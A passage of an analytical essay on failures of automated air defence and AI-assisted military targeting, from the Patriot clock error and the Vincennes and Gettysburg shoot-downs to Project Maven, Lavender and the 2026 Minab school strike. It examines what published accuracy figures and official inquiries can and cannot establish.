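| 72 | 0.2472 seconds | 494 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The shift is the timing error multiplied by the target's speed. GAO's distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the Scud speed given elsewhere in the report, about 1,680 metres a second, the shift after 100 hours would be roughly 575 metres. Both this and GAO's own figure are far beyond the 137 metres at which the system loses the target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

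The Army originally designed Patriot to move often, run for a few hours at a time and shoot at aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles an hour. After one hour, the error for such an aircraft would be a harmless 2 metres or so. The same code became dangerous when the Army left batteries in fixed positions for days and used them against targets more than twice as fast.

The Army had evidence of the fault two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews had connected data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February the Patriot programme office received data showing the gate 20% off centre after eight hours. Because the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50% after 20 hours, enough for the system to lose track of a Scud. According to GAO, Army officials did not work this out and presumed that no crew would run a battery that long. They released corrected software on 16 February.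 Five days later, they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Restarting the system takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero, so a warning to restart every eight hours would have been enough to keep the gate on target. The program was deterministic, and anyone with the code could have calculated its error in advance, but nobody had told the crew how often to restart it.

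GAO explained why the battery did not fire, but its account cannot show that a Patriot would have hit the Scud, because nobody knows how often Patriots succeeded when they were fired in 1991.

### Disputed interception rates

The Army's project manager said Patriot had succeeded against 70% of the Iraqi Scuds. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), testimony given to Congress that April, found that the two main documents behind this figure did not support it. The Army then revised its assessment, which GAO reviewed in a September report, also titled *Operation Desert Storm* (1992). The report found strong evidence of a destroyed target, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for about 9% of engagements. It found weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close, for another 16%.

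The 9% is the share of engagements with good evidence of success, not an estimate of the success rate. The auditors concluded that the data needed for a reliable rate did not exist. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders did not use the external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. A Scud that fell apart was also ambiguous evidence, because Scuds in that war sometimes broke up in flight without being hit.

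Theodore Postol, a professor of science, technology and national security policy, went further and argued that Patriot had destroyed no Scud warheads at all. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) notes that he relied heavily on 140 videos shot by television crews. An American television camera records about 30 frames a second, and a Scud travels about 56 metres between frames, so such videos are poor evidence of what happened at interception, though better evidence of where warheads exploded. The two sides were also partly counting different things, since a Patriot can hit the body of a Scud without destroying the warhead, which then still falls on the city.

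The record from the 2003 invasion of Iraq is much better. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes, based on sufficient observations from other sensors, and judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

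Nine successes in nine attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 28%. The board acknowledges that these missiles were relatively slow and did not break up as the Scuds had. The result is good evidence that Patriot could stop that kind of missile, but it is not enough to predict performance against a faster one or a salvo of fifty.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

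In the same war, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes.

The Defense Science Board compares the same two mistakes with about 41,000 coalition flights, a rate of roughly one in 20,000. Both figures are correct. The Board's figure is the risk per flight, which matters to a pilot, while the 18% is the share of engaged targets that were friendly, which matters to an officer about to fire. The 18% also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have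 made up 0.2% of engagements. With only 11 engagements, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%, even if the engagements were independent.

The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait on 22 March when the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors, which fall into four groups.

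In one group of failures, the rules worked as written. The criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew followed the rules of engagement. The fault was in the specification, so checking the system against it would not have found the problem.

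Identification signals also failed. The Tornado's transponder did not answer the Patriot's encrypted query, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted signal, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The Defense Science Board reported that the encrypted system performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

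The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry considered that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The airspace planners had also written the return procedures without accounting for where the Patriots were.

Training was also a factor. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised mainly on generic threats rather than false alarms. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had waited. Hawley puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two may be measuring from different moments, but the difference matters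 because a crew can call the neighbouring battery in a minute but could hardly do so in ten seconds.

American and British officials emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story on the US investigation, attributes the misidentification to the failed British transponder. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) accepted that the transponder had failed but told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and also cited the American classification criteria and rules of engagement. Each government had a reason to stress the other's share. The British account is more convincing because transponder failures are ordinary, and the rules should have allowed for them.

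### An order that fired a missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The system could then select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

This precaution contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries below were in automatic mode with a target already selected, so the first launcher to become ready fired, and its missile destroyed the F/A-18.

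Each part had worked as designed. Viewed as a state machine, the system had a "ready" state that was harmless in manual operation but amounted to an order to fire in automatic mode. Hawley writes that the director either did not know this or did not remember it under pressure. A model checker could have found the sequence if someone had used it to check whether a launcher could fire without a separate order to engage. However, the standby procedure was improvised during the war, so nobody would have included it in the model.

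Hawley traces the underlying problem to the 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that Patriot's automatic mode had borrowed its logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft and tracks are often ambiguous. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after 1991, when crews needed the mode's speed against Scuds and the Army believed it had worked well. Hawley had argued for caution in 1992, so he has an interest in being proved right. But the Defense Science Board also concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to a war with some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

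The Army had reason to expect the misclassifications. According to Hawley's 2007 report, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could confuse one kind of target with another, but this information did not reach operator training. The Army's own inquiry criticised that training as "rote drills". The corrections that CNAS credits to the Army took more than one attempt. In an Army exercise to test new Patriot software a few years after the war, Hawley's team still saw crews engage friendly aircraft under conditions like those of 2003.

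### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong reading

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The data from the ship's Aegis combat system were largely right. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending toward them at the speed of a fighter. The captain ordered two missiles fired when it was nine miles away.

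The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* stresses that the ship's screens showed the correct figures and that at least one nearby ship had read them correctly. Anonymous officials quoted in the newspaper's *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* said that the frigates Montgomery and Sides had both reported the aircraft as level or climbing. The editorial attributes the error to the men seeing what they expected to see. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and an attack by an Iranian fighter would have fitted the situation.

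Aegis may have contributed too. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, a secondary account, the system combined two ships' tracks of the airliner under one number and gave the other number, 4474, to a distant US Navy jet. When the captain asked about track 4474, he learned that it was descending, but this described the jet, not the airliner. If this account is right, the system helped to mislead the crew even though each figure on the screen was correct, because it had reassigned a track number they were using. This would explain one mistaken report, but not why officers repeatedly misread the airliner's own data.

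A rule requiring a person to approve every launch would not have prevented either the Vincennes disaster or the one at Dhahran. Better classification software would have done little to help the Vincennes crew, and the Dhahran crew could not have corrected their system's clock by watching the screen more closely.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken them for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking ships in the area. One missile destroyed its target after both aviators ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's 152-page investigation, adds that the ship targeted a third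 jet but did not fire at it. The officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report.

The ship's identification system had been failing intermittently, and so had Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know the identification system was not working. They also believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

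Bayes's rule shows why it matters whether a crew knows about such a fault. In the earlier example, a missing reply raised the probability that a track was hostile from 1% to 16%, because friendly aircraft rarely fail to answer. If the ship's equipment cannot process replies, every aircraft seems silent, so a missing reply is no evidence either way and the probability should stay at 1%. Neither a crew nor a program can make this correction without information that the equipment has failed.

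Other safeguards were weak that night. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and its crew had taken no part in planning that day's strikes.

The investigators held the captain responsible. They judged his decision to fire wrong given all the information available to him, though they also found that he had little grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, of forceful backup on the cruiser and of cohesion in the group. It does not mention the identification system, although a Navy officer told reporters that the identification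 fault affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. The summary therefore gives the impression that training alone could prevent a repetition.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Less is known about the most recent cases. On the night of 1 March 2026, US time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter is suspected instead. A former US pilot called the incident perplexing because the first step in an air-defence mission is to send an identification query. In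 September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service lists all three as losses to friendly fire, though this does not establish the cause.

On 4 December, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and was rescued. Pitas and Lang (2026) report in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* that, according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, another US aircraft brought the jet down through "incorrect targeting". A full investigation is under way.

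The loss of these four aircraft cannot yet be counted as a failure of automated air defence. If fighter pilots fired the missiles, the errors may have come more from cockpit procedures than from software. The losses do show that modern air forces still misidentify their own side's aircraft.

### What inquiries can establish

Inquiries are most reliable when they explain a technical mechanism. GAO's auditors examined the Patriot's code down to individual machine instructions and checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations, which anyone can repeat. Findings about what a crew saw or believed depend more on memory, and the Defense Science Board warns that there is often too little data to determine the exact causes of such incidents.

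The Gettysburg case shows why inquiries cannot supply failure rates. More than 30 US warships, including the Gettysburg, took part in the fighting, and the identification fault was widespread. On most nights, it evidently did not lead a ship to shoot down a friendly jet. To find out how much the fault raised the risk, investigators would have to compare many nights with it and many without it. Similarly, British investigators could conclude that a transponder reply would have saved the Tornado, but not which of the eight factors they listed most often endangers aircraft.

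Judgements about blame are less consistent than findings about mechanisms. The Pentagon cleared the crew of the Vincennes, who had misread correct data, while the Gettysburg's captain lost his command. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found that he had enough information to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, and he has a point, since the board knew that the track was false and the director had seconds to work it out.

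Patriot and Aegis relied on rules and calculations that engineers could read, yet they repeatedly surprised their operators. In most of these cases, someone else already knew the fact that the operators lacked. The Patriot office had the Israeli data, testers knew about the misclassifications, and the engineers who designed the launcher logic presumably knew what "ready" meant in automatic mode. The systems were fairly predictable for those people and much less so for a crew with a minute to decide. It might have helped to give crews a running-time limit in hours, a warning that the identification equipment had failed, or a display showing that the next launcher to become ready would fire. Making the rules more explicit would not have helped, because they were already explicit.

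Armed forces could estimate error rates if they recorded near misses as well as accidents. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls between Patriots and friendly aircraft in 1991, but the US batteries had no recorders running. The Army could have estimated an error rate twelve years before the Tornado was lost if it had logged every friendly aircraft that a system labelled hostile, including those the crew recognised in time.

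## Learned recognition and targeting tools in combat

No government has published an inquiry into a learned system in combat as detailed as GAO's report on the Patriot at Dhahran. Most of what outsiders know comes from the officers who ran the programmes, the companies that sell the products, and journalists with anonymous sources. They have supplied a few percentages, which others often quote as if they all measured the same thing.

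### Project Maven's recognition accuracy

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to have learned models pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, because its drones recorded far more than analysts could watch. The name now covers more than those models. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes them from Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that shows their detections on a map alongside many other kinds of data. The published accuracy figures are for the models and do not show how often the whole platform leads people to the right target.

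The oldest figures, from December 2017, appear in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), which describes a trial with video from a small ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. After a few days, the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time. Just over a week into the trial, after a handful of software updates, accuracy was around 80%. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the area had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training videos, and animals the models had not seen. This is distribution shift, and a quick recovery after retraining is plausible. But a model that engineers have adjusted for a week to one landscape may do much worse in another. The article also does not give the number of objects or the scoring method.

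Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson gives a less flattering account of the early months in her 2026 book *Project Maven*. She told Hendrix, in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that in Somalia the software processed each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off and distracted the analysts. According to Kraus's review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), the special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid it picked out a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen, but more than half its detections were wrong.

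Both accounts can be true, because software can have high recall and low precision. If it correctly labels 80 of the 100 real objects in a video, mislabels the other 20 and draws another 100 boxes around rocks and shadows, its recall is 80%, but 60% of its boxes are wrong. A general might therefore quote the 80% figure for software that an analyst, who has to look at every box, remembers as mostly wrong.

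Manson reported Maven's test results in a February 2024 Bloomberg article. It opens with soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps destroying a tank that an AI program had found in a live-fire exercise, as quoted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the article, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for the corps' human analysts. Military Times adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, and attributes the figures to Pentagon data.

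The 60% figure is not evidence that Maven got worse after 2017, because the models, sensors and targets had all changed. The comparison with people is also hard to interpret unless both saw the same images. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to say whether its algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no human baseline. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software can search areas that no analyst has time to look at. This is reasonable, because a program that finds 60% of the tanks in 1,000 square kilometres may be more useful than an analyst who finds 84% of those in ten, if someone can filter out the program's false alarms.

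Manson's book is also the source of the reported fall in accuracy from about 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines. In The Wire China interview, she gives the second figure as "30 percent accuracy or lower" and attributes the fall to different objects and a largely green background. In Ukraine in 2022, the models could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were useless for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

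In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that the Americans responded by collecting satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and asking their suppliers to retrain the models, sometimes overnight. The scores recovered over time. By May 2022, according to Kraus, the corps was often sending Ukraine "points of interest", a term chosen to avoid calling them targets. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The counts show that officers found the system worth using, but not how many points were correct.

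These drops are credible because laboratory tests with new scenes and viewing angles produced drops of similar size, and because people inside the project had little reason to exaggerate. The drops matter most at the start of a war, when the army has the fewest images of the place and the enemy's equipment.

Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven until 2021, pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in real wars because he saw no other way to improve them and to teach soldiers when to trust them. The war in Ukraine partly supports his view, since nobody had enough pictures of Russian tanks in snow until the invasion. But developers can collect such pictures without letting the model influence a strike. They can run it in the background on live video, compare its labels with the analysts', and show its output to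 the people choosing targets only once it does well enough.

The military has collected large numbers of images of Chinese ships since 2023. Officials have shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer, but a demonstration doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Manson says that its accuracy is "not where anyone would want it to be", and that spray on the lens can interrupt tracking on a boat with one camera. Her sources still expect commanders to accept more errors at sea, because a missile that misses a ship usually hits water. The same error rate would be much harder to justify in a city.

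### Drones that finish an attack without a radio link

Both armies in Ukraine use large numbers of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching live video. The link often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone gets close to a jammer or descends behind trees and hills. With terminal guidance, an onboard computer can complete the attack without the link. The pilot puts a box around the target while the picture is still clear, and the computer stores the image inside the box. In each new frame, it searches near the target's expected position for the patch that looks most similar, then steers to keep that patch in the centre.

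Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres a second loses its link to the pilot 300 metres from a truck. Covering that distance takes ten seconds, during which a truck moving at 10 metres a second travels 100 metres. The drone would miss if it held its course, but a working tracker could let it follow the truck. If the truck passes behind a tree or close to a similar truck, the tracker may switch to the wrong object, and the pilot can no longer correct it or call off the attack.

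A tracker that follows a target chosen by a person may use a learned network or a much older, hand-written method of comparing image patches. Automatic target recognition, in which the software finds the target itself, is considerably harder, and claims about "AI drones" often confuse the two.

The best-known claims come from people close to the industry. In October 2024, Reuters quoted Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence companies. He said that most units hit their targets with 30–50% of these drones, that new pilots might manage only 10%, and that AI could raise the rate to about 80%. In 2025, the CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation had already raised success rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. Neither Makarchuk's forecast nor Bondar's reported result came with a published count of flights.

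A reported hit rate also depends on which flights are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, and 40 break down, get jammed on the way or never find a target. If terminal guidance brings 80% of the other 60 to their targets, 48 drones hit. The maker can truthfully advertise 80%, but a supply officer ordering drones should plan for 48%. Comparing guided attacks with all other attacks also exaggerates the benefit of guidance, because pilots can lock a tracker only onto targets they can see clearly, which are easier to hit anyway.

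The effectiveness of terminal guidance is also hard to measure. When the link fails, the video usually stops too, so the crew cannot see whether the drone hit. Unless a second drone is watching, somebody has to guess the outcome of the very attacks where terminal guidance matters.

More recent evidence on automatic recognition is less favorable. In March 2026, Military Times quoted Matviyuk, a developer at the Ukrainian company Aero Center, as saying that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more", because targets are camouflaged. The 80% figure is compatible with this because it describes attacks rather than the search for targets. Matviyuk gave no count either, but a developer has little reason to understate what such software can do. Manson told Bateman that automatic recognition has also been unsuccessful on the American drones she investigated, partly because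 the military's algorithms were difficult to fit to drones from many companies and partly because the algorithms arrived late.

Ukraine could settle the question about terminal guidance fairly easily. A unit could switch on the tracker in a randomly chosen half of its drones and have a second drone film every attack. Manson expects Ukraine and Russia to produce about four million drones each this year, so a trial with a few hundred would cost little compared with buying the wrong module for the rest.

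### Lavender and Gospel

Unlike Maven's recognisers, which label objects, Israel's Lavender reportedly scores people. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an account based on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, then scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched. Frequently changing phones or addresses, or being in a messaging group with a known militant, could raise the score. Early in the war, according to the officers, the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

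Such a pattern can easily fit the wrong person, because civilians in a war also change phones and addresses often. The officers said the system sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, whose communications resembled those of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or had received a militant's old phone.

The officers put the error rate at about 10%. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked, and concluded that about 90% belonged to the armed groups. The army then approved the lists for wide use. A sample of 300 would be large enough to be informative, since chance alone would leave the true error rate between about 7% and 14%. The bigger uncertainty is how the staff decided who was a militant. If they relied on the same phone records as the software, they could easily have repeated its mistakes.

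Even a 10% error rate would require a very selective program. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30,000 of a million adults are militants, and the program marks 90% of them and only 1% of everyone else. It marks 27,000 militants and 9,700 civilians, so 26% of the people it marks are civilians. To get this down to about 10%, it could mark no more than about 3,000 civilians, or 0.3% of them. Small changes in the cut-off score can therefore change the error rate a lot. The officers said the criteria varied during the war and sometimes became broader. A test result from before such a change would not apply after it.

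Human review did little to correct these errors, if the account is accurate. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

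The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check whether each target meets the conditions in international law and in its own rules. Part of the dispute is about definitions, because a database that stores a score for every person becomes a way of selecting targets if officers treat a high score as sufficient. How thoroughly officers checked targets is a factual question that review logs could settle, but Israel has not released any.

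Less is known about the accuracy of Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that an AI system in its targeting directorate produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. This count doesn't measure accuracy, because a system can reach it by finding real military sites faster or by accepting weaker evidence.

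### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), reports that Maven Smart System helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's recognition models, told Manson that computer vision had raised American capacity from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. The first month's average was about 430 targets a day, far below 5,000. A shortage of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets may have limited the strikes. By July, the American commander was reportedly saying that the target list was mostly exhausted.

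The platform combines several methods. Central Command (CENTCOM) connected it to 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Learned models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone images. A user selects one, and a recommendation algorithm ranks the available aircraft and weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack from the same screen. The map also shows blue outlines around schools, hospitals and other places not to be attacked, according to the 2024 summary of Bloomberg's article. A school that nobody has recorded as a school would not be outlined.

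The platform's language tools ran on Anthropic's Claude, but reports disagree about what the model did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Manson similarly told Bateman that language models do not find the targets but speed up the steps that lead to a decision. These last two accounts fit better with CSIS's description of the tools, which search documents, answer questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Even in this role, the model has considerable influence, because an officer is more likely to examine a site that a summary mentions than one it leaves out.

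CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is mostly about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people with the platform performed as well as a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. If 20 people each spent a 12-hour shift only checking targets, they would have about 14 minutes per target for 1,000 targets and less than three minutes for 5,000. Central Command had many more people than this, and some of the first day's targets had probably been on its lists for years. The checks could therefore have been thorough despite the campaign's pace, but nobody has published evidence that they were.

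Insider accounts suggest that people are checking less. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In the targeting process that Manson studied in 2023 and 2024, computers replaced people at three of the six points where they had acted and left them supervising at a fourth. In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), she warned that the ability to cross-check was eroding. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also doubted that human approval is enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on operators are a reason to take these concerns seriously, although none of them involved Maven's users.

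### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Newsweek gives 156, including 120 children. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible, but the government has not publicly accepted this.

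Most of the detail about the Minab school strike comes from officials who described the Pentagon's internal inquiry to journalists. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation published in September. The officials blamed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. These causes would need different remedies.

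The first was an outdated record. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images had long shown new walls, separate entrances and a playground. Outdated records have caused similar disasters without any AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav military office, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

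An American analyst noticed the change at Minab in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of an American press report. Newsweek refers to "ignored warnings", but The Decoder says nobody ever saw the analyst's note. If the targeting staff never received it, they did not ignore it, and stricter discipline among them would have made no difference. Connecting the two databases might have saved the school.

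Reliance on AI is the hardest of these causes to assess. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But even a simple program that ranks database entries may recommend a school if the database lists it as a military base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly argues that human reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. There is no public evidence that an image recogniser mistook the school for something else.

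According to the officials, some people at Central Command had assumed that Maven would flag outdated or inconsistent information about a target. Palantir's spokesperson told reporters that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, the staff wrongly predicted what their own system would do. This kind of failure of operational predictability can also occur without a learned model. Manson told Hendrix about a much simpler device that US forces used in Afghanistan in 2001. Its battery ran out while they were calling in a strike. When it came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans.

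A written rule could have provided the check that the staff expected. The age of a record is a number, so software can block any target whose record is older than a set limit until an analyst has compared the record with a recent image. If 400 of the first 1,000 targets had old records, analysts would have had to review 400 more sites before the attack. But they could have done much of this work in peacetime, because buildings do not move and the walls at Minab had been visible for years.

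In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably an ordinary human mistake. By September, officials were including over-reliance on AI among the causes. The inquiry may have found new evidence, or reporters may have spoken to different people. Officials who defend the software also have a reason to blame the staff, and vice versa.

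The companies' statements leave the role of their software largely unclear. Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. His claim not to know is believable, because Manson found that companies cannot see how the military uses their tools on classified networks. The retired general David Petraeus also believes a person made the final decision at Minab. He and Amodei may well be right, but a person who relies on a false record to approve a target cannot correct the error.

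The Pentagon could resolve much of this by publishing its findings. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and the command has held it since. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted in July that there was still no final account. The Pentagon had not released one by 26 November. The public therefore does not know what Maven displayed about the site, who reviewed it and for how long, or whether a language model had processed the file. It also does not know how many other targets had equally old records, so it cannot tell whether Minab was an isolated error or the worst of many.

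### Why combat accuracy figures are weak evidence

An accuracy figure is the fraction of cases judged correct, so a reader needs to know what people counted as a case and who judged the results. The best-known claims leave out at least one of these details.

| Claim | Out of what | Who judged the result | Position of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, about 80% in 2017 | Objects in one drone's video, number unknown | Not stated | The general overseeing the project |
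| Maven, 60% against 84% for people | Objects in tests, number unknown | Not stated | The Pentagon, through Bloomberg |
| Drones with terminal guidance, 70% to 80% | Possibly launches, possibly attacks after a lock | Probably crews, often without video of the impact | People close to Ukraine's drone industry |
| Lavender, about 90% | Several hundred people on its list | Israeli intelligence staff | Anonymous officers; the military disputes their account |

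In a laboratory, researchers know which vehicle is in each picture because they set up the scene. In war, the evidence needed to check an identification is often under rubble or behind enemy lines, and the two sides may disagree about the facts even afterwards. An army will report few mistakes if it counts everyone it kills in a military building as a fighter, and its enemy will report many if it counts its own dead fighters as civilians.

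Some errors are more likely to become public than others. Journalists and the United Nations investigate a strike on a school full of children, but a strike on an empty warehouse that the software mistook for a weapons store may never become known. The man in the bushes in Somalia is known because the project's supporters had a reason to tell the story, but nobody has published how many people the software missed on other raids. As with accident inquiries, the known cases therefore can't be used to calculate an error rate.

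In 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team later claimed that the civilians would have lived if Google employees' resistance had not delayed the project. This is possible, but the same team had seen its models fail in new places. Researchers could test the claim by running the models on recordings of that strike and of many strikes on real militants, without telling the analysts which was which. The claim would have some support if the models raised an alarm about the Kabul strike but not about most of the strikes on militants.

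When people who built or sold a system report that it failed in snow, in green terrain or against camouflage, their accounts are good evidence that accuracy depends heavily on conditions. They are speaking against their own interest, and laboratory tests found the same pattern. The exact percentages are still unreliable.

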